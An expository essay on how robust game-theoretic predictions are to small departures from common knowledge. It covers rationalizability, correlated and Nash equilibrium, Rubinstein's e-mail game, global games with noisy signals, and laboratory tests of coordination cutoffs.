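# How far game-theoretic predictions survive small departures from common knowledge of rationality and payoffs

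## What the standard solution concepts assume about knowledge

Game theory studies decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others choose, typically decisions such as how firms set prices, how much bidders offer at an auction and whether states arm. A *game* lists the players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that represent preferences, and a player who is uncertain weighs them by probability. A *solution concept* is a rule that picks out the combinations of actions an analyst should expect in each game.

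The usual solution concepts come with idealised assumptions about the players. Each player is rational, meaning that she chooses an action with the highest expected payoff given her beliefs. Each also knows the others' payoffs, knows that the others are rational, knows that they know all this, and so on without end. Hardly anyone thinks real players meet these assumptions, so the practical question is whether the predictions become only slightly less accurate when the assumptions are nearly true, or whether a one-in-a-thousand doubt can overturn them.

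### A game with two stable outcomes

Two players each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. Choosing A gives a payoff of 0 whatever the other player does. Choosing B gives a payoff of 2 if the other player also chooses B, and −3 otherwise. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 0, −3 |
| **B** | −3, 0 | 2, 2 |

An action is a *best response* to a belief when no other action has a higher expected payoff under that belief. If a player thinks the other will choose B with probability $q$, her expected payoff from B is $2q - 3(1-q) = 5q - 3$, so B is a best response exactly when $q \ge 3/5$. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which everyone's action is a best response to what the others do. Both (A, A) and (B, B) are Nash equilibria, and both are *strict*, meaning that a player who changes action alone loses, by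 3 units in the first case and 2 in the second. In a third equilibrium, each player randomises and chooses B with probability 3/5, which leaves the other indifferent between A and B, so this equilibrium is not strict.

Because both equilibria are strict, they survive if every payoff changes by less than 1, provided everyone knows the new payoffs. (B, B) is better for both players, but A is safer, because B loses half a unit on average against an opponent who is equally likely to play either action. This makes (A, A) the *risk-dominant* equilibrium.

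Nash equilibrium is a demanding prediction, since it requires each player's expectations to be right. A more cautious analyst might only rule out actions that make no sense under any expectation. One action *strictly dominates* another if it pays more whatever the others do. A game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) shows how far this can go. Ann chooses a row and Bob a column:

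| | r | c | l |
|---|---|---|---|
| **z** | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| **y** | 1, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **x** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

For Bob, r pays less than l in every row, so a rational Bob never chooses it. With r gone, z pays Ann less than x in both remaining columns, so z is deleted too, and the process stops there. The actions that remain after repeatedly deleting those that are never a best response are called *rationalizable*. With two players, repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions leaves the same set, provided that domination by a random mixture of actions counts. With three or more, the two procedures agree only if a player may believe that her opponents' choices are correlated. Deleting z depends on what Ann believes about Bob, but she need not be certain that he will avoid r, because z becomes a best response only if she gives r a probability of at least 4/11.

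Rationalizability rules out neither action in the A/B game, because each is a best response to the belief that the other player will choose it too. All four outcomes are therefore rationalizable, including the mismatches.

*Correlated equilibrium* lies between the two concepts. A hypothetical mediator draws a pair of actions at random and tells each player only her own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. For example, the mediator might draw (B, B) with probability 0.4 and each of the other three pairs with probability 0.2. A player told B believes with probability 2/3 that the other was also told B, which is above the 3/5 she needs to play B. A player told A puts that probability at 1/2, so she prefers A. Both players therefore obey, but they choose different actions with probability 0.4.

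### Knowledge and common knowledge

Game theorists usually model what players know, including what they know about each other's knowledge, with *information partitions*, which Robert Aumann brought into game theory in 1976. The model starts with a set of possible states of the world. Each player's partition divides the states into cells, and when a state occurs she learns only which cell contains it. An event is a set of states, and she *knows* it when her whole cell lies inside that set. The event is *mutual knowledge* when every player knows it. It is *common knowledge* when every player knows it, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on without end.

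Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives an example with six states. Player 1's information cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, and player 2's are {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5} and {6}. Player 1 knows the event {3, 4, 5, 6} at states 4, 5 and 6, and player 2 knows it at 3, 4, 5 and 6, so it is mutual knowledge at 4, 5 and 6. But at state 4 player 2 cannot rule out state 3, where player 1 does not know the event, so everyone knows that everyone knows it only at 5 and 6. At state 5 player 1 cannot rule out state 4, so the next level of knowledge holds only at state 6, where the event is common knowledge.

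At state 5, both players know that the event holds, and both know that both know it. But player 1 cannot rule out state 4. At state 4, player 2 could not rule out state 3, and at state 3, player 1 could not rule out state 2, where the event is false. An event is common knowledge only if no such chain, however long, leads to a state where it is false. Common knowledge usually comes from something public that everyone is bound to notice whenever it happens.

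Most of game theory uses belief with probability 1 instead of knowledge in this strict sense. If we lower that probability to some $p < 1$ at every level, we get common $p$-belief, which is one natural candidate for "almost common knowledge".

Partitions are convenient when the analyst can list the states. But a player who is unsure of her opponent's payoffs may also be unsure what he believes about hers, what he thinks she believes about his, and so on without end. These beliefs about beliefs are called *higher-order beliefs*. John Harsanyi's papers of 1967–68 represent them by giving each player a *type*, which fixes the player's payoffs and a probability distribution over the other players' types. Because those types also have beliefs, the analyst can derive every level of a player's beliefs from a short list of types. In a *game of incomplete information*, each player knows her own type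 and has only beliefs about the others' types. An equilibrium assigns to each type an action that is best given what the other types do.

Modellers usually add a *common prior*, a single distribution over everyone's types. Each player forms her beliefs by conditioning this distribution on her own type. In effect, modellers make the substantial assumption that people disagree only because they have had different information.

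### What each prediction requires

Rationalizability requires the least. Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce proposed it independently in 1984, and later work showed that if all players are rational and there is common belief in their rationality, they choose actions that survive repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. Conversely, for any combination of surviving actions, one can construct a set of types who choose it, are rational and commonly believe that they are. Each further round of deletion requires another layer of belief. Bob drops r because he is rational, while Ann drops z because she is rational and believes Bob is. A finite game allows only finitely many rounds of deletion, so only finitely many layers are needed.

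Correlated equilibrium needs a common prior as well. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann 1987) showed that if players have a common prior and it is common knowledge that they maximise expected payoff, the outcome is a correlated equilibrium. In every state, each player's action is optimal given her information, so it is still optimal when her expected payoffs are averaged, using the common prior, over all the states in which she takes it. The action is therefore optimal given only that she takes it, which is the condition for obeying a mediator who recommends it. Without a common prior the same argument works, but each player averages with her own probabilities, so the correlated equilibrium is only subjective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* includes this distinction in its statement of the theorem.

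The A/B game shows how much the common prior assumption contributes. Without a common prior, the row player can choose A because she is certain her opponent will choose A, while he chooses B because he is certain she will choose B. Both are rational and common belief in rationality holds, yet they mismatch every time. With a common prior, the obedience conditions require enough probability on (A, A) and (B, B) that the probability of a mismatch is at most 12/25.

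*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger 1995) shows that Nash equilibrium does not require common knowledge of rationality. The paper begins with the nearly trivial observation that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others are doing, their actions form a Nash equilibrium. Nobody has to know that anybody else is rational. In one of the paper's examples, two players coordinate on an equilibrium while one of them thinks it 50 per cent likely that the other is of an irrational type.

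"Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium" (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) states its main results in terms of *conjectures*, the probabilities that players assign to one another's actions. In a two-player game, if both players know the payoffs, know that both are rational and know each other's conjectures, then the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. This requires only mutual knowledge, not common knowledge. The column player is certain of the row player's payoffs, her conjecture and her rationality, so any action he thinks she might take must be optimal against her conjecture. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed.

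With three or more players, the conditions for Nash equilibrium are stronger. Payoffs and rationality still need only be mutual knowledge, but the players must have a common prior and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which mutual knowledge of the conjectures is not enough. Two players, Rowena and Colin, play matching pennies, each showing heads or tails with equal probability. A third, Matt, chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. If the coins were independent, the bet would be worth 1.5, so Matt takes the 2 in the only Nash equilibrium. But Matt's information leads him to think a match has probability 3/4, which makes the bet worth 2.25, so he bets. He does so even though everyone is rational, everyone knows everyone's conjecture, and any two players have the same conjecture about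 the third. The failure persists in larger versions of the example, where the conjectures can be mutually known to any finite order.

Brandl and Brandt (2023), in *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium*, credit later work by Barelli (2009), Hellman (2013), and Bach and Tsakas (2014) with showing that the results hold under weaker common-knowledge assumptions.

Common knowledge of rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for Nash equilibrium. The argument for equilibrium relies instead on players knowing one another's actions or conjectures, and it is unclear how they would know these in a game they play only once, choosing simultaneously. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the statistics the salesman has on people like her, but say they do not want to make too much of it. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul also doubt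 the common prior, and they find the whole case for Nash equilibrium from knowledge and belief unsatisfactory. Even when the players' conjectures are in equilibrium, their actions need not be. If each player in the A/B game expects the other to choose B with probability 3/5, the conjectures are in equilibrium, but both players are indifferent, so one may choose A while the other chooses B.

Small doubts about payoffs can make Nash predictions fail, even though these predictions do not need common knowledge of payoffs. The theorems take the players' conjectures as given, and such doubts can change those conjectures.

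### Doubt about payoffs and doubt about rationality

Standard solution concepts assume that players know one another's payoffs and know one another to be rational. Aumann and Brandenburger's framework separates these assumptions. In it, a type has beliefs, payoffs and an action, and is irrational if the action does not maximise its expected payoff. In games of incomplete information, however, Harsanyi and his successors followed the convention that every type optimises.

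One can still represent irrational players in such games by giving them unusual payoffs. Suppose there is a chance $\varepsilon$ that the column player chooses A out of habit or confusion. We can replace him in that case with a rational player who gets 1 from A and 0 from B whatever anyone else does. A is dominant for this player, so he chooses it regardless of his beliefs. He is a *committed type*. The row player's best choice is the same under either description, because her expected payoff depends only on how likely A is. If the ordinary column player chooses B, then B is worth $2(1-\varepsilon) - 3\varepsilon = 2 - 5\varepsilon$ to her, and she should choose it as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 2/5. A player who errs at random can be modeled as a lottery over committed types, one for each action. Harsanyi argued more generally that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces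 to uncertainty about payoffs. For example, an action that may be unavailable can be modeled as one that may have an extremely low payoff.

The committed type has a small probability, but his payoffs are very different from the original ones. Strictness protects (B, B) against a slight change in payoffs that everyone knows about, but a small chance of a very different opponent is another kind of departure, and strictness gives no general guarantee against it.

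The translation is exact for a single simultaneous choice but needs more care when the game has several moves. After a strange move, the other players must decide whether it was an isolated slip or came from a type who will go on behaving strangely, because the two call for different replies. The committed type's payoff of 1 should also not count as a real benefit when adding up the players' welfare, since it is there only to produce the behaviour.

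### What counts as approximately the same

A variant of the A/B game distinguishes several possible meanings of "the prediction survives". Let the column player be committed to A with probability 0.01 and ordinary otherwise. The row player has an alarm that always rings when he is committed and rings falsely with overall probability 0.01. When it rings, she thinks it 50 per cent likely that he is committed, so B is worth at most −1/2 to her and she chooses A. When it is silent, she knows that he is ordinary. An ordinary column player thinks the alarm has rung with probability about 1 per cent, and if he expects her to choose B whenever it is silent, B is worth about 1.95 to him. So there is an equilibrium in which the players play (B, B) 98 per cent of the time.

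On average, then, behaviour stays close to the prediction (B, B). Brandl and Brandt measure the distance between two strategy profiles by summing the absolute changes in each player's action probabilities and taking the largest sum, which here is 0.04. But one type, the row player who hears the alarm, does the opposite of what (B, B) prescribes. If she chose B even when the alarm rang, she would forgo half a unit in those cases, but only 0.01 on average over all cases. Always choosing B is therefore very nearly optimal before she knows whether the alarm will ring, which makes it part of an *approximate equilibrium*, one in which nobody can gain more than some small amount by deviating. Once the alarm has rung, choosing B loses her the full half unit, which is no longer small.

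The variant's closeness to the original game can be measured by an outside observer's beliefs or by the players' own. An observer who knows only the prior assigns probability 0.99 to the original payoffs. By that measure, the variant is an *elaboration* of the A/B game, a game that coincides with it except with small probability. The row player who has just heard the alarm assigns probability one half to the original payoffs. The choice of measure greatly affects the results, because a fact can be very probable overall while some types seriously doubt it and other types worry about meeting those who do.

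Then there is the matter of how many nearby games, and how many of their equilibria, have to agree. In the variant with the alarm it is also an equilibrium for every type to choose A, so some equilibria resemble (B, B) and others do not. Dekel and Gul distinguish two requirements on a solution concept. On one, it must not exclude an outcome of a game that it would accept in some game where the original is almost common certainty. This catches the analyst who discards (A, A) because both players would prefer (B, B), if her own rule would admit (A, A) after a slight change in what the players believe. On the other, whatever it predicts must remain a prediction in all such nearby games, which is what someone who means to rely on (B, B) would want to know. (Brandl and Brandt prove robustness of yet another kind, in which the axioms that single out Nash equilibrium hold only approximately and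 the solutions are approximate equilibria. The players' knowledge does not come into it.)

Which solution concepts meet the second requirement depends on what "almost" means. According to Dekel and Gul, Monderer and Samet showed that approximate Nash equilibrium meets it under a strong notion of almost common certainty, while Kajii and Morris, using a weaker notion, found that the only standard concept to meet it is a unique correlated equilibrium. The A/B game has many correlated equilibria, so it does not satisfy this condition.

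## How a remote doubt about payoffs spreads into present choices

In the variant with the alarm, a row player who hears it switches to A, but the column player still chooses B. Under other patterns of information, the doubt can spread further. Suppose some unlikely type always chooses A. Anyone who thinks she is probably facing that type will choose A too, which gives anyone who thinks he is probably facing her a reason to choose A, and the reasoning repeats from there. Game theorists call this step-by-step argument *contagion*. It can apply even to players who know that the payoffs are the ordinary ones, know that the other player knows it, and so on for a hundred levels.

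### The e-mail game

The best-known example is adapted from the *coordinated attack problem*, a puzzle from computer science. Two generals camp on hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if both attack, but a general who attacks alone loses her army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may catch any messenger. The problem is to find a plan under which they sometimes attack but neither ever attacks alone.

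If neither general may attack alone, no plan can have them attack together unless they would do so without hearing from each other at all. Suppose there were a plan in which they attack only after some messages arrive, and consider the case with the fewest successful messages. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so she attacks even if it didn't. The other general must then attack without having received it. So they also attack after one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that this case had the fewest.

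Real generals might accept a small risk of attacking alone. If messengers get through 99 times in 100, the sender could attack and expect the other general to attack too. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) analyzed a closely related problem in which players weigh such risks by their probability, and showed that they can still fail to coordinate.

His game has two states. In state b, which has a prior probability below one half, each player gets M if both choose B, a player who chooses B alone gets −L, and a player who chooses A gets 0. With M = 2 and L = 3, this is the A/B game of the running example. In state a, each player gets 2 if both choose A, a player who chooses B alone gets −3, and every other payoff is 0. So in state a, B is never better than A, and it is worse if the other player might choose A.

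Only player 1 learns the state. If it is b, her computer automatically sends a message to player 2's computer, which sends back a confirmation, which her computer confirms in turn, and so on. Each message has a small probability e of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player then sees how many messages his or her own computer has sent, and chooses A or B. With e = 0.01, an average of 99 messages get through in state b, so after a typical exchange both players know the state, both know that both know it, and so on for dozens of levels.

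They choose A anyway. The argument starts in state a, where player 1 chooses A. (Strictly speaking this is an assumption, because she would be indifferent if she were certain that player 2 would choose B.)

If player 2's computer has sent nothing, either the state is a, or it is b and the first message was lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets the prior probability of state a at 0.51. With e = 0.01, player 2 is then about 99 per cent sure that the state is a. His expected payoff is about 1.98 from A and at most −2.95 from B, so he chooses A.

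Now suppose that player 1's computer has sent one message and received no reply. She knows the state is b. Perhaps her message went missing, which has probability e. Or it arrived and the confirmation went missing, which has probability (1 − e)e. Given that one of these happened, the probability that her own message went missing is

$$\frac{e}{e+(1-e)e}=\frac{1}{2-e}.$$

This is slightly more than one half, because the confirmation can only go missing if the original message has arrived. If her message didn't arrive, player 2 has sent nothing and will choose A. Even if he would choose B in the other case, her expected payoff from B is only

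$$\frac{-L+(1-e)M}{2-e}.$$

The numerator is negative because L > M. With M = 2, L = 3 and e = 0.01, B is worth at most −0.51 and A is worth 0, so she chooses A.

When player 2's computer has sent one confirmation and heard nothing back, he thinks it slightly more likely than not that the confirmation went missing. In that case player 1's count is still 1 and she chooses A, so he chooses A too. By the same reasoning, player 1 chooses A with a count of 2, then player 2 does, and so on for every higher count. Each player always thinks it slightly more likely that the exchange broke down at the earlier of the two possible points, so state b is never common *p*-belief for any *p* of one half or more.

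If state b were common knowledge, both players could get 2 by choosing B. In the e-mail game they get 0 in state b unless the computers are perfectly reliable. The condition L > M also makes A risk dominant in state b. If L were 1 instead of 3, player 1 would expect about 0.49 from choosing B after an unanswered message, provided player 2 chooses B whenever he has heard from her. An equilibrium then exists in which he does, and the contagion stops at the players who have heard nothing.

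### What the breakdown depends on

Players can coordinate without common knowledge. Rubinstein noted that coordination on B can return if the number of messages has a fixed cap. The simplest cap allows one message and no confirmations. In state b, player 1 then thinks it 99 per cent likely that player 2 has received her message. If he chooses B whenever he has received it, B is worth 2(0.99) − 3(0.01) = 1.95 to her. A player 2 who has received the message knows the state and can expect her to choose B. So in state b they coordinate on B 99 per cent of the time, with far less knowledge of each other's knowledge than in the original game.

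Raising the cap on messages leaves the players worse off, because each extra confirmation is another message that can be lost. With a cap of K messages, the induction still implies that any player who waits for a reply and gets none plays A. Only the player who sends the last permitted message has no reply to wait for. The players can therefore coordinate on B only if all K messages arrive, which has probability (1 − e)^K in state b. For K = 100 and e = 0.01, that is 37 per cent.

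The players can also coordinate on B again if both of them lose when their choices differ. In the original payoffs, A is safe in state b. Suppose each player now loses 3 from a mismatch. After one unanswered message, player 1 still assigns a probability of slightly less than one half to player 2 having received it. If he chooses B when he receives it, B is worth −0.51 to her, as before, but A is now worth −1.49, because she loses 3 if she chooses A and he chooses B. She therefore chooses B, and the induction fails at that step.

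Rubinstein also found it hard to believe that anyone who saw the number 17 on the screen would choose A. The deduction that leads to A is correct, so his doubt is about whether people would follow it. Someone who stops reasoning about what "she thinks that I think" after a few steps never gets from 17 back to 0, and may well choose B.

Later variants of the e-mail game show more precisely what prevents coordination. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) has a mediator give both players the same kind of information about the state, whereas in Rubinstein's game one player knows the state and the other has to hear from her. Suppose the mediator sends each player a separate message in state b, each with probability e of going missing, and nobody confirms anything. A player who receives a message knows the state and thinks the other has probability 1 − e of knowing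 it too. The players can therefore coordinate on B as long as e is below 2/5, the same limit as for the chance of a committed type. When both messages arrive, the state is only mutual knowledge, since neither player knows that the other knows. One level of knowledge supports B here, even though a hundred levels don't support it in the e-mail game. Coordination depends on how confident each player can be that the other is in a position to choose B, and a long exchange of confirmations does surprisingly little to provide that confidence.

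Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, showed that the breakdown in the two-computer story still occurs when messages are timed more realistically. It also occurs with more than two players who hold public meetings, as long as they never all meet at once. Each meeting can make something common knowledge among those present but not in the whole group.

Morris is more guarded about players who choose whether to communicate, concluding only that the result may be robust. His caution is understandable, because voluntary messages allow at least one equilibrium with coordination. If player 2 never confirms, player 1 learns nothing from his silence, and the players are back in the game with a single message. Player 2 has no reason to start confirming, since player 1 will choose B anyway. Whether players would settle on this equilibrium remains an open question.

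*An experimental study of e-mail games with strategic information transmission and communication cost* examines a version of Rubinstein's game in which players choose whether to send messages and sending them is costly, so it bears only indirectly on the original game's automatic confirmations. Morris (2002), in *Coordination, Communication, and Common Knowledge*, admits that these puzzles can seem far from practical concerns but argues that they help interpret evidence on how people coordinate under uncertainty. Most of the evidence below comes from a related class of games, in which nobody sends messages and the doubt comes from small measurement errors.

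### The same contagion with noisy signals

In a *global game*, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a little noise. The idea comes from van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. To put the running example into such a range, let A always pay 0, and let B pay t if the other player also chooses B and t − 5 if not. At t = 2 these are the familiar payoffs of 2 and −3. (This is the standard example in a survey by Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, with every payoff multiplied by 5.)

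If everyone knew t, there would be three cases. When t is below 0, A is better whatever the other player does, and when t is above 5, B is. When t is between 0 and 5, (A, A) and (B, B) are both equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the players will reach.

Now suppose that neither player knows t exactly. Each sees a private signal x, equal to t plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. For simplicity, every value of t is equally likely in advance. A player who sees x then has x as her average estimate of t, and thinks the other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below x.

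That last belief determines what the players do. Suppose both players choose B when their signal is above some cutoff k, and A otherwise. A player whose signal is exactly k thinks the other will choose B with probability 1/2, so B is worth k − 2.5 to her. She must be indifferent between A and B at the cutoff, so k = 2.5. This cutoff doesn't depend on σ, so however accurate the signals are, players who see signals close to 2 choose A.

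This calculation assumes that the players use cutoffs. Contagion shows that they have no alternative:

1. A player with a signal below 0 expects B to lose even if the other player joins her, so she chooses A. In effect she is a committed type.
2. A player with a signal slightly above 0 thinks it almost 50 per cent likely that the other player's signal is below 0. That is far too much risk for a prize close to 0, so she chooses A as well.
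3. This raises the lowest signal at which anyone could choose B, which makes B too risky for players with slightly higher signals, and so on.

If players choose A at every signal below k, the next bound is the x that solves

$$x = 5\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{k-x}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The left-hand side is what B pays on average if the other player joins in, and the right-hand side is the penalty of 5 times the probability that the other player's signal is below k. Take σ = 0.71, so that the gap between the two players' signals has a standard deviation of about 1. Starting from k = 0, the bounds are then roughly 0.91, 1.46, 1.81 and 2.04, so a player with a signal of 2 must choose A after five rounds, counting the one that started at 0. The bounds go on rising towards 2.5. The same argument runs downwards from 5, above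 which B is the better action regardless, and forces B on everyone with a signal above 2.5. Nothing else survives.

With more accurate signals, the contagion moves in smaller steps but ends at the same place. Suppose that t is 2 and σ is 0.1. A signal of 2 is then 20 standard deviations from the region where A is better regardless, so neither player seriously considers that t might be below 0, or that the other player thinks it might be. Reaching a signal of 2 takes more than twenty rounds of deletion. Even so, a player chooses B only if her signal exceeds 2.5, which happens about three times in ten million. Morris and Shin mention that van Damme traced this "grain of doubt" effect to Thomas Schelling's 1960 analysis of surprise attacks.

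Morris and Shin point out that a player can reach the same answer without working through those twenty rounds, by supposing that the other player is equally likely to choose either action and then choosing what is best. For two players, this is the definition of risk dominance. In a large population, where the payoff to B is t minus 5 times the share of people who choose A, the corresponding rule is to treat every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the cutoff is again 2.5. They offer this as a shortcut for an economist to find the outcome, and say explicitly that it doesn't describe how the players reason.

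The result covers all two-player games with two actions, including those with different payoffs for the two players. As the noise vanishes, repeated deletion leaves only the game's unique equilibrium if it has one, and the risk-dominant equilibrium if it has two strict ones. The exact shape of the noise makes no difference. With more players and more actions, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved that a single outcome still survives in games where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others, but which outcome it is may depend on fine details of the noise. (And doubts that don't take the form of noisy signals can select other outcomes altogether.)

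### Why precise public information brings back both equilibria

The argument so far relies on a player at the cutoff having no idea whether the other player's signal is higher or lower than hers. Public information can give her some idea. Suppose both players also see the same public report y, which measures t with noise of standard deviation τ. Each player then estimates t by averaging her private signal and y, with more weight on the more accurate one.

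If the public report is very accurate, a player whose estimate is above y can guess that her private signal was unusually high and that the other player's is probably lower. A player whose estimate is below y will expect the other's to be higher. So a player near a proposed cutoff no longer thinks the other is equally likely to be on either side of it. She can be almost certain that the other is above the cutoff and will choose B if the cutoff is well below y, or that the other will choose A if it is well above y, and both expectations are self-fulfilling.

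Morris and Shin give the exact condition. In the payoffs used here, there is a single equilibrium whatever the public report turns out to be if

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2+2\tau^2}\;\le\;\frac{2\pi}{25}\approx 0.25.$$

(In their units the penalty for choosing B alone is 1, and the right-hand side is 2π.) When the inequality fails, there are several equilibria for some values of the report. Uniqueness therefore requires private signals that are accurate relative to the public one. Because the public standard deviation is raised to the fourth power, a modest improvement in public information can be enough to eliminate uniqueness.

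Suppose that the public report is y = 2 and that both the report and the private signals have a standard deviation of 0.5. The left-hand side is then about 2.7, well above the limit. There are three equilibrium cutoffs for a player's estimate of t: one just above 0, one near 1.8 and one just below 5. With the lowest cutoff, almost everyone whose estimate is near 2 chooses B, while with the highest, almost everyone chooses A. A slightly noisy public report therefore restores the previous section's prediction that the A/B game has two stable outcomes.

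If the private signals improve to a standard deviation of 0.1 and the public report stays the same, the left-hand side falls to 0.08 and the equilibrium is unique again, but its cutoff is about 3.1 instead of 2.5. The report counts for only 4 per cent of each player's own estimate, but it makes both players noticeably more cautious because each knows that the other has seen the same discouraging number. Morris and Shin call the extra influence that a signal gains by being public the *publicity multiplier*, and use it to explain why financial markets appear to overreact to central bank announcements that contain little new information.

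Michael Chwe's 1998 study of the price of television advertising during the Super Bowl, where the cost per viewer is exceptionally high, provides indirect evidence that publicity has a value of its own. Viewers of those advertisements know that a huge number of other people are watching too, which should be worth most to sellers of products that people prefer to buy if others do. Chwe classified products in advance, putting the Apple Macintosh and beer in this group and batteries outside it, and found that sellers of products in the group paid the premium for large audiences. The study doesn't show whether anybody's behaviour follows the equilibrium cutoffs.

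### Speculative attacks in the laboratory

That requires an experiment that controls the payoffs and the noise. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports one based on a model of currency crises, in which traders decide whether to sell a currency and profit from selling only if enough others also sell. An earlier version, *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001), describes 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona with 345 students, 15 to a session.

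The instructions did not mention currencies. Students chose between A, which paid a fixed amount T, and B, which paid Y if at least 15(80 − Y)/Z of the 15 students chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y raised the prize and lowered the number of students needed. With Z = 60 and Y = 50, for example, B needed eight. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, and in the other 12 each student saw only a private number within 10 of Y. Each session had two stages, one with T = 20 and one with T = 50. Each stage had eight rounds of ten decisions, and after every round the students learned how many people had chosen B.

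When everyone sees Y, many patterns of behaviour are consistent with equilibrium. For Z = 60, everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both equilibria whenever Y lies between T and 76. With private signals there is only one equilibrium, and it has a single cutoff. The table compares the theoretical cutoffs with the average values of Y above which B succeeded in groups of first-time student participants. The efficient cutoff is T, because when Y is above T everyone gains if everyone chooses B. The global-game limit is the cutoff that remains as private noise shrinks to nothing.

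| T | Z | Efficient cutoff | Global-game limit | Equilibrium with private signals | Observed, private signals | Observed, Y public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 33.33 | 32.36 | 29.44 | 26.58 |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | 44.00 | 41.84 | 44.16 | 40.47 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 | 60.00 | 60.98 | 52.80 | 51.63 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 64.00 | 66.03 | 54.74 | 52.78 |

About 92 per cent of the inexperienced students' choices in a round fitted a cutoff rule that never picked an obviously inferior action, and the cutoffs rose when the safe payoff rose and when success required more people, both as the theory of global games would suggest. With T = 20 and Z = 60, the observed cutoffs were within a few points of the prediction, but with T = 50 they were about 8 to 11 points below it, close to the efficient cutoff.

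Whether Y was public made much less difference than the theory might suggest. After controlling for other differences between sessions, public information lowered the cutoff by 2.45 points, which raised the prior probability of a successful attack by about 3 percentage points. Although the theory has multiple equilibria when Y is public, public information did not make behaviour in the laboratory erratic. Cutoffs varied about as much between groups as they did with private signals, and within a group they were, if anything, easier to predict. With Y public, a single value of Y separated failures of B from successes in 24 of 26 stages, against 9 of 24 with private signals. Some of that gap arises because private signals make the number of people choosing B partly a matter of luck.

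The widespread use of cutoffs is weaker evidence for contagion than it looks because, as Heinemann and colleagues observe, a cutoff is the best reply to almost any sensible guess about the others, including the guess that they choose at random. Students could arrive at one without any deletion, and other experiments cited in the paper suggest that people rarely get beyond three levels of beliefs about beliefs. A cruder rule fits some of the data rather well. If each student thought that every other student would independently choose B with probability 1/2, she would expect about seven others to do so, with little variation. That belief implies cutoffs of 51.48 and 56.00 in the two treatments with T = 50, much closer to the observed cutoffs than the global-game limit is. It does worse with T = 20 and Z = 60, where it implies 48.00.

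The groups' history also affected cutoffs, which were about 5 points lower in the stage with T = 20 when the group had already played the stage with T = 50. The paper suggests that students who had seen their group succeed with B at values of Y only slightly above 50 carried that confidence into the new stage. The equilibrium calculation does not allow for this effect, because neither the payoffs nor the signals depend on earlier play.

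### More accurate signals and more confident players

Heinemann and colleagues kept the noise in the private signals fixed. The theory's most distinctive claim is about what happens as that noise shrinks. Szkup and Trevino (2020) tested this claim directly in *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*. They had 202 undergraduates at New York University play in pairs for 50 rounds. The safe action paid 0. The risky action cost 18 and returned an amount θ if θ was at least 100, or if θ was positive and the partner also chose the risky action. The computer drew θ from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 50. Some pairs saw θ exactly, and others saw private signals of θ with noise that had a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 20.

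The efficient cutoff is 18 and the risk-dominant one is 36. With noisy signals, players should rely on their prior knowledge that θ is usually high, so they take the risk even at low signals. As the signals improve, they rely less on that knowledge, and the player at the cutoff becomes less sure what her partner will do, which should push the cutoff up towards 36. The table shows the predicted and estimated cutoffs. In separate sessions, the experimenters also asked 58 of the students to guess θ and estimate how likely their partner was to take the risky action.

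| Standard deviation of signals | Predicted cutoff | Observed | Observed when students also reported beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | several equilibria | 22.11 | – |
| 1 | 35.31 | 27.61 | 19.24 |
| 10 | 28.31 | 40.16 | 28.76 |
| 20 | 18.73 | 35.79 | 40.72 |

The students became bolder as their signals became more accurate, although the theory predicts more caution. With the most accurate signals their cutoffs moved towards the efficient one, and when they saw θ exactly, over 77 per cent of them set their cutoff at 18. In the sessions without questions about beliefs, 93 per cent of those with private signals used cutoffs, so haphazard behaviour doesn't explain the failed prediction.

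When θ = 30, the risky action yields 12 if the partner joins in and −18 if not, exactly six times the A/B game's payoffs of 2 and −3. In the sessions without questions about beliefs, the typical choice at a signal of 30 was the opposite of the predicted one at all three noise levels. With a standard deviation of 1, contagion implies that a student who sees this signal should play safe, but the average observed cutoff was 27.61, so the typical student took the risk. With the two noisier signals, students should have taken the risk, but they typically played safe.

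The reported beliefs help to explain this. Students estimated θ well, particularly when their signals were accurate. But with accurate signals, they thought the partner more likely to take the risk than the equilibrium calculation implies, and with the noisiest signals they thought it less likely. Contagion requires a player near the cutoff to think her partner equally likely to take the risk or not, and students with accurate signals did not think this. Their estimates were close to how often students with similar signals actually took the risk, so choosing the risky action was a reasonable response to how the others were playing.

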